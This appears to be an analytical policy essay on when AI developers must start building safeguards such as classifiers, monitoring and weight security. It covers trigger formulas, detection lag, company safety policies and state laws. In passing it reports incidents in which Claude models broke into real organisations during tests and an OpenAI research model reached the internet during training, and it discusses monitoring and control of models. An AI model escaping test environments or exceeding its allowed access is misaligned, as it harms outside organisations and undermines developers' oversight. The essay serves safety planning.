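OpenAI adopted the two targets in September 2026. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that complex cases involving third parties will generally take longer than either target allows. OpenAI can warn a victim or a regulator privately before it publishes, even when the public report is slow. A company used to working in business days will need a different routine to meet a 72-hour deadline that runs through a weekend. Anthropic found its incidents on a Friday and sent its notices on the Monday.

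A short deadline also forces a developer to report before it understands what happened. Anthropic revised its account of its own incidents, which shows how easily a first explanation can be wrong. This seems a good reason to keep the first report brief and correct it later. A victim mainly needs to know which system the model entered and how, and can wait for an explanation of why it did so.

Neither deadline addresses slow detection. California's 15 days start at discovery, so a developer that rarely reads its transcripts can know very little about its incidents and still comply fully. In Anthropic's January incident, the seven months before discovery mattered far more than the few days afterwards. Requiring developers to check their logs within a certain time would address this delay more directly, although it would take a lot of computing power.

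### What developers managed to improvise

Some incident response must exist in advance, but some can be built after it is needed. Anthropic had no adequate monitoring of its evaluations in July but had built some by the end of August. OpenAI extended its monitoring in about four weeks. Engineers who already know the systems can build new detectors quickly, just as they can patch jailbreaks quickly.

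AI also reduces the number of people an investigation needs. A person spending one minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed would have needed about 85 years of full-time work. People still have to judge what the software finds, and they make mistakes. In a separate programme to check its training environments, Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

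Neither company appears to have published how long it took to recruit and train its response staff. Both could borrow engineers from other teams, which is much faster than hiring. A small developer with an equally capable model couldn't move 150 people to security, so one to two months is probably a best case for building monitoring and controls after an incident.

Information-sharing worked better than expected given how informal it was. Anthropic started its search two days after reading OpenAI's public disclosure. But companies that rely on public announcements must wait until a competitor is ready to disclose an embarrassing incident. A private channel could carry earlier and less certain warnings. There is little public evidence of how well the Frontier Model Forum handles urgent warnings about incidents.

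Logs are the clearest example of something a developer can't improvise, because an archive that goes back a year takes a year to build, however much the developer spends. A tested off switch and a list of contacts take far less time to prepare, but a developer that starts on them during an emergency loses the hours or days they were supposed to save.

Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic security controls could have prevented a lot of these incidents, in which case the money might be better spent on prevention than on response. Anthropic believes its own cases wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended. But the company thought they were sealed, and it learned that they weren't by searching old transcripts as part of its response.

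These incidents were also fairly easy to handle. Anthropic's models stuck to the exercises they had been given and never tried to conceal what they had done, so the transcripts showed what had happened. A state stealing model weights would try to hide the theft, and might succeed for years. A developer that got through the summer of 2026 by improvising shouldn't expect that to work against a state.

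## Calculating how early a trigger must fire

A safeguard will be ready on time only if the developer starts building it while models are below the dangerous level. If the work takes a year and the capability doubles every six months, the developer must start when models are at a quarter of that level. If the work takes three years, the starting point falls to one sixty-fourth, when the danger looks remote and may never arrive.

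### The formula

Let C* be the dangerous level of a capability, d its doubling time, L the safeguard's lead time and E the detection lag, with all times in months. For the safeguard to work on the day a model reaches C*, the developer must start building it L months before. The developer also needs E months to detect that a model has reached the trigger level. The trigger must therefore be set at the level that models reach L + E months before they reach C*.

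During those months the capability doubles (L + E)/d times. Counting back from C*, each doubling halves the level, which gives

trigger level = C* × 2^(−(L + E)/d)

A confirmed trigger fires E months after a model reaches the dangerous level C*, and the safeguard is ready L months after that, so the exposure lasts L + E months if the model is in use throughout. Newer models also keep improving during that time. If L + E is 12 months and capability doubles every 6 months, they will be at four times C* when the safeguard is ready, and a safeguard designed for weaker models may no longer be good enough.

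The table applies the formula to four invented cases. The last column assumes, for illustration, that the danger begins when models can complete 16-hour tasks.

| Example | L + E | d | Trigger level | Task length at the trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A developer's first strong misuse classifier | 12 months | 6 months | 1/4 | 4 hours |
| Weight security against the most capable states | 36 months | 6 months | 1/64 | 15 minutes |
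| A later classifier, built by an experienced team | 4 months | 4 months | 1/2 | 8 hours |
| The same classifier, with a seven-month safety margin | 4 + 7 months | 4 months | 0.15 | 2.4 hours |

A safety margin is extra time that the developer allows in case something goes wrong. The margin in the last row would cover a jump like that of Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI gave a range of 3 to 13 months for that jump, which would put the trigger anywhere from 0.30 to 0.05. If progress is that uneven, even a safeguard that is quick to build needs an early start.

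Each safeguard needs its own trigger because lead times differ so much. A developer can also split a slow safeguard into stages. For example, if capabilities double every six months, and ignoring detection lag, a developer could wait until models reach half the dangerous level to begin the six-month activation of SL5, but would have to start construction far earlier.

As Lewis argues, AI capability has no natural unit, so a model at a quarter of the dangerous level isn't a quarter as dangerous. The formula doesn't need such a unit because it uses the level only to estimate timing. It requires only that models usually take L + E months to go from the trigger level to C*. But timing is hard to estimate in some ranges. Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a small improvement can carry a model through that whole range. A 15-minute trigger, like the one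 in the table, is in the middle of it.

### Scores that rise by a fixed amount

Some measures rise by about the same number of points each year instead of doubling. If the dangerous score is I* and the index rises g points a year, then

trigger score = I* − g × (L + E)/12

Epoch's general index has been rising about 14 points a year. Nobody has established the score at which the danger would begin, but if it were 200, a safeguard that takes 12 months to build would need a trigger at 186, and one that takes 36 months would need a trigger at 158. The best model in November 2026 scored 174. At the usual rate, models would reach 200 about 22 months later, so a developer that started the 36-month safeguard then would finish it about 14 months late.

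### Why detection is slow near a threshold

Running the tests is the shorter part of the detection lag. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, because it has to set up access, rerun failed tests and check for cheating. It also skips some models, and in May 2026 it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Outsiders may wait longer for results. METR's summary of an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 (METR, 2026) came out on 9 November, almost seven weeks after the 23 September date it gives for its observations.

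Deciding what the results mean can take much longer, especially when a model is close to the threshold. Suppose a test is typically wrong by 20 per cent, and the developer wants a result that is clear of the threshold by twice the typical error. The number of independent tests it needs is roughly

n = (2 × typical error / distance above the threshold)²

One test is enough to show that a model 40 per cent above the threshold has crossed it. A model 10 per cent above needs 16 tests, and one 5 per cent above needs 64. Repeating the same flawed test doesn't help, since it will be wrong in the same way each time. The developer could wait for models to improve until the crossing is obvious, but with a six-month doubling time, a rise of 40 per cent takes about three months.

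Statisticians have a general result for this problem, which they call quickest change detection. *Data-Efficient Minimax Quickest Change Detection with Composite Post-Change Distribution* (2014) reviews a lower limit on the average delay before any method can detect a change:

delay ≥ |log α| / D

The limit holds approximately when false alarms are rare. α is the false-alarm rate the observer will accept, and D measures how different the data look after the change. Near a threshold, D is tiny because a model just above it produces almost the same results as one just below. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) draws the same conclusion for a standard detection method. Real detection is probably harder because the theory assumes a single abrupt change and a steady stream of data, whereas AI capabilities grow gradually and new models arrive every few months.

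Anthropic faced this problem in August 2026, when it had to judge whether AI had doubled the speed of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put the effect below a factor of two in its public report. In the private version, it also gave a central estimate just under two, but considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and no available measurement could reliably distinguish that from 2. On 5 November, almost four months after the date of the models in question, METR could still conclude only that the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold.

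Testers can also delay a verdict by continuing to look for ways to get better performance out of a model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that there is always some way to do this, so testing has no obvious end. The paper suggests putting in as much effort as a motivated attacker would, but leaves open how much effort is appropriate.

### A mathematical model of testing

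Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, worked out how the quality of testing affects the detection lag. Their model places all dangers on a single scale of severity. At each level of severity, tests have a sensitivity, r, which is the rate at which they reveal that an AI system has a capability that dangerous. The developer's estimate of the system's danger is the highest severity that any test has revealed. The model rules out false positives, so this estimate is a lower bound on how dangerous the system is.

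If the true level is y, the chance that the estimate is no higher than some level z is

P(estimate ≤ z) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from z to y

When sensitivity is a constant k, the chance of missing a system x levels above the threshold is e^(−kx). This is close to 1 when x is small, because few tests fall between the threshold and the system's true level.

In one example, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5 and AI systems gain one level per time step. With sensitive tests, the developer detects the crossing 0.5 steps late on average. With tests a quarter as sensitive, the developer detects it 1.5 steps late on average and has just under a 10 per cent chance of never detecting it. These results correspond to k values of about 2 and 0.5, which give the sensitive tests a 14 per cent chance of missing a system one level above the threshold and the weaker tests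 a 61 per cent chance.

If a step were one four-month generation of models, the detection lags would be two and six months. With a four-month doubling time, the developer with weaker tests would have to set its trigger at half the level the other developer could use.

Consistent testing matters too. When Bova and colleagues reduced sensitivity to 0.1 above level 6, as might happen if testers ran out of money, the chance of missing the crossing rose to about 40 per cent with the weaker tests. It was about 10 per cent with the sensitive tests, which usually detected the crossing between levels 5 and 6. If the threshold itself was in the poorly tested range, the chance of missing it was more than 80 per cent with either set of tests.

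A developer that tests only for the most severe dangers can't see models approaching the threshold. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the testing budget between severe dangers and those near the current estimate. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) similarly recommends testing both at the critical level and within a margin of it. An early trigger depends on this second group of tests because they show when a model has reached the warning level.

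Delay makes good testing harder. A developer that starts late has less time to build tests, so it must spend more to reach the same sensitivity. It also has fewer past results showing how fast the danger is growing, so it may build its tests for the wrong level of danger.

Competition makes such delays more likely. Companies that want to release first give testers less time and invest less in new tests. In the simulation of Bova and colleagues, tests built with an early burst of funding stay accurate for a while. Capabilities then outgrow the tests, which greatly underestimate them just after the threshold. The earlier accuracy makes this more dangerous because it encourages people to trust the tests. A company facing a deadline may also dismiss a correct warning as a false positive.

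Bova and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration and say their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. They couldn't infer the sensitivity of any real set of tests. Their model can't show how often a trigger fires unnecessarily, because it rules out false positives. But the model does give good reason to think detection lag depends heavily on how much developers invest in tests before they need them.

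### When the inputs are wrong

Nobody knows C* precisely for any important danger. If the developer's estimate is too high by a factor f, the safeguard will be late by

d × log2(f)

months. With a four-month doubling time, the factor of 2.3 by which ErnestScribbler found METR's time horizons could be wrong is a timing error of about five months. The error matters less if the developer sets both the trigger and C* on the same test, because much of it then cancels out.

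Measurements of the most capable models are less certain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a gap of almost 15 months of progress if time horizons double every four months. METR (2026) also warned in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one mistake lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent, or a little over a month of progress.

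Growth may speed up after the developer has set its trigger. Suppose a developer needed 12 months to build a safeguard and relied on AISI's November 2025 estimate that hacking capability doubled every 8 months. It would have set its trigger at 35 per cent of the dangerous level. Under the February estimate of 4.7 months per doubling, the right trigger was 17 per cent. Models at the old trigger would have reached the dangerous level in about seven months, leaving the safeguard five months late. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year.

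Steady acceleration makes slow-to-build safeguards later than quick ones. Suppose a trigger is timed on the assumption that every doubling takes six months, but each one after the first takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. A 12-month safeguard would be less than three weeks late, while a 36-month one would be about eight months late.

Lead times are also uncertain, so planning for the average is risky. If a safeguard is equally likely to take 6 or 18 months, a developer that allows 12 has a 50% chance of finishing six months late. Allowing 18 months avoids this, but if the capability doubles every six months, the trigger must then fire at an eighth of the dangerous level instead of a quarter.

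AI could shorten L by doing some of the building. If it halved L, E and d together, the trigger level would not change, because it depends only on the ratio (L + E)/d. The lead time for safeguards made mostly of software might shrink as fast as the doubling time d. The lead time for a secure data centre probably wouldn't, since AI can do little to speed up physical steps such as the setting of concrete. If L + E fell only from 36 months to 27 while d fell from 6 months to 3, the trigger level would drop from 1/64 to 1/512.

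*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating test results as lower bounds and keeping conservative safety margins. This is sensible for most of these errors, but each extra month of margin lowers the trigger threshold and makes a false alarm more likely.

### Late triggers and false ones

An early trigger always fires on a model that isn't yet dangerous. It proves false if no dangerous model follows. To see how the risk grows, suppose that after each doubling there is a fixed chance that the capability will double again before progress stalls:

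| Trigger level | Doublings still needed | Danger follows, if each doubling has an 80% chance | Danger follows, if each has a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 1 | 80% | 95% |
| 1/4 | 2 | 64% | 90% |
| 0.15 | 2.75 | 54% | 87% |
| 1/64 | 6 | 26% | 74% |

If each doubling has an 80 per cent chance of happening, about three-quarters of the triggers set at 1/64 would be false alarms. The 95 per cent column may be more accurate for programming and hacking, where METR has seen no sign that growth is slowing.

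The table leaves out another kind of false trigger, in which models reach the expected score but still can't do the dangerous task. Naam estimated that task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. If the danger depends on performance in messy real work, and the 33-fold gap persists, a trigger based only on benchmarks would fire about 20 months too early at a four-month doubling time.

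A low trigger that applied to every company would also catch many models from developers that never get near the frontier. Most of these developers would have to start building expensive safeguards against a capability their models will never have.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) describes the same trade-off in change-detection theory, where a higher alarm threshold produces fewer false alarms but longer delays. *Minimum Delay Object Detection From Video* (2019) notes that with no limit on false alarms, the fastest rule is to raise the alarm immediately. For an AI developer, that would mean starting work on every safeguard today. By the lower bound on delay given earlier, cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 doubles the minimum delay.

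Moving the trigger therefore reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Better tests can reduce both. A shorter lead time can too, because it lets the developer wait until the danger is closer and easier to predict. In the 80 per cent case, cutting L + E from 36 months to 12 would raise the chance that the trigger is justified from 26 to 64 per cent.

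## When company policies and laws require safeguards to be ready

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have strengthened safeguards, or started work on them, before confirming that a model was dangerous. But the rules that take effect earliest usually require the least, such as extra tests or a written forecast. Most laws take effect on fixed dates, which legislators choose without knowing what models will be able to do by then.

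| What starts the duty | Example | What the developer must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmation that a model has crossed a threshold | OpenAI's 2025 rule for critical capabilities | Halt further development |
| A warning score | Google DeepMind's alert thresholds | Test more often and speed up work on safeguards |
| Failure to rule the capability out | Anthropic's rule for Claude Opus 4 | Have ASL-3 working before release |
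| A forecast | The EU's Code of Practice | Estimate when models will reach the next level of risk |
| A fixed date | Illinois's audit law | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 |

### The ASL-3 decision

In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for a model without knowing whether it needed them. The threshold concerned models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was far enough below the threshold not to need the stronger safeguards. But that model had improved on some test tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to soon approach or cross the threshold.

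After that release, Anthropic decided to protect its next top model whatever the tests showed. It said it wanted to have the safeguards before it might need them, and to start refining them early because it expected them to need a lot of work.

The next top model, Claude Opus 4, clearly beat Sonnet 3.7 on several weapons-related tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested. Anthropic still couldn't establish whether the model had crossed the threshold. The company released Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May and said it might return to weaker safeguards if further testing showed they were enough. Claude Sonnet 4, from the same generation, had improved less and didn't get ASL-3 safeguards.

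Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had required it to make the case that each new model was far enough from the threshold. It couldn't do so for Opus 4, so the model needed ASL-3 safeguards. These were ready in time because Anthropic had started the final stretch of work based on a forecast. If it had waited for Opus 4's test results, it would probably have had to hold the model back for about three months or release it without the classifiers.

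The lead time for ASL-3 was longer than the three months between the two releases, since the standard and the classifier research both predated the first release. When Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 in October 2024, it was already developing the classifiers, the monitoring and the response to jailbreaks, and many of the security measures were in place. After Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to finish this work in time for a particular model.

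Anthropic may never have found out whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3. Nine months after the release, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, but this meant only that the company could no longer rule out the risk. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models become available before such trials finish. If its policy had required safeguards only after a dangerous capability was confirmed, Anthropic might still have been waiting to apply them.

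The evidence would look the same if Opus 4 had never had the capability. In Active Site's trial, models from mid-2025 gave novices no clear benefit, which is some reason to think Opus 4 lacked it.

### Promises that Anthropic softened

The security standard that Anthropic met in May 2025 was weaker than the one it had set itself a few weeks earlier. On 14 May, eight days before the release, it amended its policy so that ASL-3 no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. The policy had previously made an explicit exception only for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this. It also thought that too few employees could steal the weights to affect the risk much. This argument is reasonable for biological weapons, but the change came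 so late that outsiders can't easily tell whether the analysis or the deadline prompted it.

Anthropic had also dropped a promise about the next level, ASL-4. In 2023 it had committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including tests that would warn when a model was approaching that level. On the day Opus 4 came out, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the current policy had capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning tests. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 version was outdated and that Anthropic had a rigorous process for changes, which the board must approve. The company had recorded this change in its policy's changelog on 31 March, but the summary on its website didn't mention it explicitly.

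The missing tests matter because a developer needs a signal to start building the next set of safeguards. Without the tests, Anthropic had to rely on judgement, as it had after Sonnet 3.7. That earlier judgement turned out well, but the company was not obliged to make a similar one again.

### From a testing buffer to a roadmap

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, included an early trigger. Its tests were supposed to leave a sixfold buffer in effective compute between current models and a dangerous one. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computing power.

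How much warning this gives depends on how fast effective compute grows. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes an example in which it grows ninefold a year. At that rate, the buffer would last

12 × log(6) / log(9) = 9.8 months

A buffer of fixed size gives less warning as progress speeds up. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year and the buffer would last less than five months.

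In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one field to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its methods didn't allow it to make confident predictions about how a scaled-up model would perform. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Its new policy replaced the sixfold figure with informal estimates of how further training and research would change the test results.

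The same revision relaxed the testing schedule. Anthropic had been running full tests after every three months of improvements made after pre-training. It now allowed six months between tests, or less if effective compute rose fourfold sooner. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. The change probably improved the tests, but it also lengthened the detection lag. At the recent rate estimated by AISI, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would grow by a factor of about 2.4 in six months.

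Anthropic's first policy would have automatically required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. In 2024, Anthropic decided that such abilities, at the level it had originally specified, didn't justify ASL-3 safeguards. It turned the threshold into a checkpoint, at which it would test the model further and speed up its preparations. A false alarm would then lead to some extra work instead of a full set of safeguards.

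In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the original was partly meant to make developers work urgently on safeguards by declaring certain models unsafe to train until the safeguards were ready. Anthropic thought this had worked for ASL-3. But it doubted that one company alone could meet the requirements at higher levels, and argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

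Version 3 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The gap is large. For models that could help expert teams make new biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use. The industry recommendation would probably require security around RAND's SL4, the level meant to defend against state hacking groups.

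Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger that required the company to stop training at a threshold unless it could be certain of safety. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* criticises Anthropic for abandoning many earlier commitments, including a commitment not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous.

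The old promise was weaker than many people thought. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability without equivalent safeguards. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep, but they still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They suggest that Anthropic could at least have committed to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals.

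Version 3 of Anthropic's policy has mixed effects on safeguards that take a long time to build. A company that must stop at a threshold has a strong reason to start building safeguards early, but also a reason not to admit it has reached the threshold. Version 3 removes much of that pressure, but it adds a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals on which Anthropic grades its own progress. Work on these goals can start without waiting for a test result, which suits slow projects such as securing model weights.

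The goals aren't binding, however, and some are only first steps. By 2 April, less than six weeks after publishing the roadmap, Anthropic had met two of them by launching its research projects on unusually ambitious security and finishing an internal report on data retention. Launching a security project only starts its lead time, so meeting that goal doesn't show when the security will be ready.

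The rewrite also removed an early threshold for AI that does AI research. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to show how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing the wrong goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3 of the policy kept only a higher threshold, for a dramatic acceleration of research. Anthropic partly made up for this by promising a risk report every three to six months, whether or not a model has crossed a threshold.

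### A threshold met by forecast

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met the higher threshold, based on progress it expected but hadn't yet seen. The February policy had defined the threshold as a model's ability to compress two years of 2018 to 2024 progress into one. By July, Anthropic had redefined it as a doubling in the rate of AI progress that the company could "observe or expect".

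The July version has three further conditions. The new rate must be double the fastest rate that Anthropic has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must be plausible that automated research explains much of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to still faster progress. If AI were making up for a slowdown elsewhere, so that overall progress stayed steady, the threshold wouldn't be met.

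Anthropic announced its decision in the prospectus for its stock market listing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the document. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it declared the threshold met, and said it had based this on the models it expected to build and how fast it was progressing overall, not on the behaviour of its existing models. The day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't appear to meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

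A forecast makes sense here because the other evidence arrives late. Benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research that produced it is over. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking Anthropic hadn't crossed the threshold by mid-July, but they couldn't be sure, and becoming sure could have taken many more months.

But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing the company's forecasts for future models, and the prospectus doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind or how much acceleration it expects. A less candid company could avoid such a trigger by predicting slower progress.

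The threshold also brings fairly mild duties. Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for threats. It will also test its models' alignment systematically and have an outside expert review its risk reports. It recommends much stronger measures for the industry, including controls that could stop a company's chief executive from misusing a model, but it doesn't promise to adopt them alone.

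Anthropic has promised to delay development at this threshold if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if all its competitors with comparable models have strong safeguards and it needs time to match them. Neither condition seems likely to be met soon. In the prospectus, Anthropic said it was still working out what meeting the threshold implied. On 30 November it announced a pause in general releases of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), but it isn't clear that the threshold was the reason.

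### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development.

OpenAI has applied its High safeguards before confirming that a model had reached the High level. In June 2025 it said it expected upcoming models to reach that level in biology and described its preparations. A month later it released ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, with those safeguards, though it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It took a similar approach to hacking. In December 2025 it said it would plan as though each new model could reach the High level, and in February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as the first to do so, again as a precaution. The gaps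 of one and two months after these announcements aren't lead times either, because OpenAI was already working on the safeguards.

OpenAI's promise to stop development takes effect later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored twelve companies' policies, found that OpenAI committed to halt only at critical capability thresholds. One such threshold, for AI that improves itself, is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If confirming that pace took three months, AI would make 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate before the halt began. OpenAI's separate rule for models forecast to reach the critical level could bring safeguards forward, but only if the company made the forecast and acted on it.

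Even so, OpenAI scored 50 per cent on this point, which put it among the four best companies, with Anthropic (before it dropped its promise), Meta and xAI. The other eight scored 25 per cent or less. Meta would stop if its model could "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a danger that a competitor's model already posed might not count. xAI said only that it might temporarily shut down a system.

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each critical level, and in 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for hacking. DeepMind thought revised versions might reach the critical level within a few months, so it began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards. A few months may be enough for an experienced team to build another misuse classifier, but it is much too short to build a first one or to make any major improvement in the security of model weights.

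An alert also depends on how often the developer tests. Of the twelve companies, only Anthropic scored full marks for a testing schedule based on both time and computing power. Microsoft promised to retest models at least every six months, and the South Korean company Naver every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. Seven companies made little or no commitment to regular testing. Companies also tended to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them in advance, so if an alert comes, their staff may first have to decide what to build.

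### Europe's forecasting duty

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring the forecast a developer needs. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories divide the risks from their models into tiers, usually by capability, and estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier they have reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. If they can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, they must deal with it before they proceed.

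The Act itself contains a smaller forecasting duty. It presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risks, and a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass that threshold, even if training hasn't finished.

The Code's estimate gives the date when the danger is expected, but the Code mostly leaves companies to work out when to start on each safeguard. It would be more useful if signatories had to give both dates together. A company could also choose a late forecast because it is convenient. Regulators can compare forecasts with what happened, but they may struggle to tell whether a wrong forecast was honest.

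### Laws have lead times too

A law that starts on a fixed date avoids arguments about test results, and developers know exactly how long they have to prepare. But models keep improving between the day a law passes and the day it applies. The last column below shows how much the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would grow in that time if it kept doubling every 4.7 months.

| Law | Approved | Duties start | Wait | Growth in task length |
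| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 3 months | 1.6 times |
| Illinois's SB 315, most duties | July 2026 | January 2027 | 5 to 6 months | 2.1 to 2.4 times |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | 12 months | 6 times |
| Illinois's SB 315, independent audits | July 2026 | 2028 | At least 17 months | At least 12 times |
| SAFE AI Act, most measures | Not passed | 18 months after approval | 18 months | 14 times |

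Europe has been even slower. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, its duties for general-purpose models began a year later, and the Commission could not enforce them until a year after that.

Some of the delay before a requirement takes effect is useful. The Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Few organisations are ready to do these audits. According to Anthropic's July policy, there were no well-established organisations or procedures for outside review of its risk reports. Auditors need time to hire specialists and agree on methods, and a requirement that began immediately might have produced some very poor audits.

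A long wait is harder to justify for emergency powers. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress approved it in January 2027, those measures wouldn't apply until the middle of 2028.

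The state laws also leave most of the timing of safeguards to the companies. California requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million per violation, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Because each company still chooses its own trigger, one whose framework requires safeguards only after a dangerous capability is confirmed can obey the law and still start building them too late.

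## Holding a model back until its safeguards are ready

If a safeguard is late, the developer can delay the model's release until the safeguard is ready. This protects the public from people who would misuse the model through the company's app or programming interface. But a thief can still steal the weights of an unreleased model, and the model can still do harm while the company's own staff use it. The protection also ends once someone else releases an equally capable model without safeguards. For Claude Mythos Preview, that took about six or seven months.

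### Four things a developer can delay

A developer can delay releasing a model to the public, letting its own staff use it, training it further, or pre-training the next one.

| What the developer delays | Risks this removes for now | Risks that remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public release | Misuse by customers | Theft of the weights, misuse by staff, harm the model does during internal work |
| Internal use | Most misuse by staff, most harm the model does at work | Theft of the stored weights, accidents during testing and training |
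| Further training | New abilities from post-training, accidents during training runs | Theft or misuse of the copies that already exist |
| The next pre-training run | All risks from the next model, which doesn't exist yet | All risks from current models |

What a developer needs to delay depends on which safeguard is late. A misuse classifier has to work by the day of release, so postponing the release is enough. Monitoring has to work before staff give the model real tasks. Weight security has to work before the developer saves the first copy of the weights, so if it isn't ready, the developer has to postpone the training run. A developer that discovers after training that its security is too weak can still delete the model, but it loses everything it spent on the run.

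Delaying a model's release doesn't prevent some kinds of incidents, including several that happened in 2026. Outside contractors got into Mythos Preview while Anthropic was restricting it to selected partners. Claude models broke into real organisations during Anthropic's own tests, and an OpenAI research model got onto the internet while it was still in training.

### Anthropic's delay with Mythos

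Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. In between, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave this account in October while answering a critic from the advocacy group Encode AI (Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*). He listed the delay among nine decisions that had cost the company commercially, and thought Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

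Constantin puts the delay at four months, but safeguards probably account for only part of that. Any new model spends some time in-house before release, and Anthropic was still improving this one after its staff started using it in late February. The nine weeks between the announcement on 7 April and the release of Claude Fable 5, the version with classifiers, are a better estimate of the time the company gave up for safeguards.

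A delay of that length was enough because the missing safeguard was a classifier, which Anthropic already knew how to build. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published by Anthropic, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software during the delay. But defenders outside the programme, presumably including many smaller organisations, did not have access to the model.

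### How quickly a rival caught up

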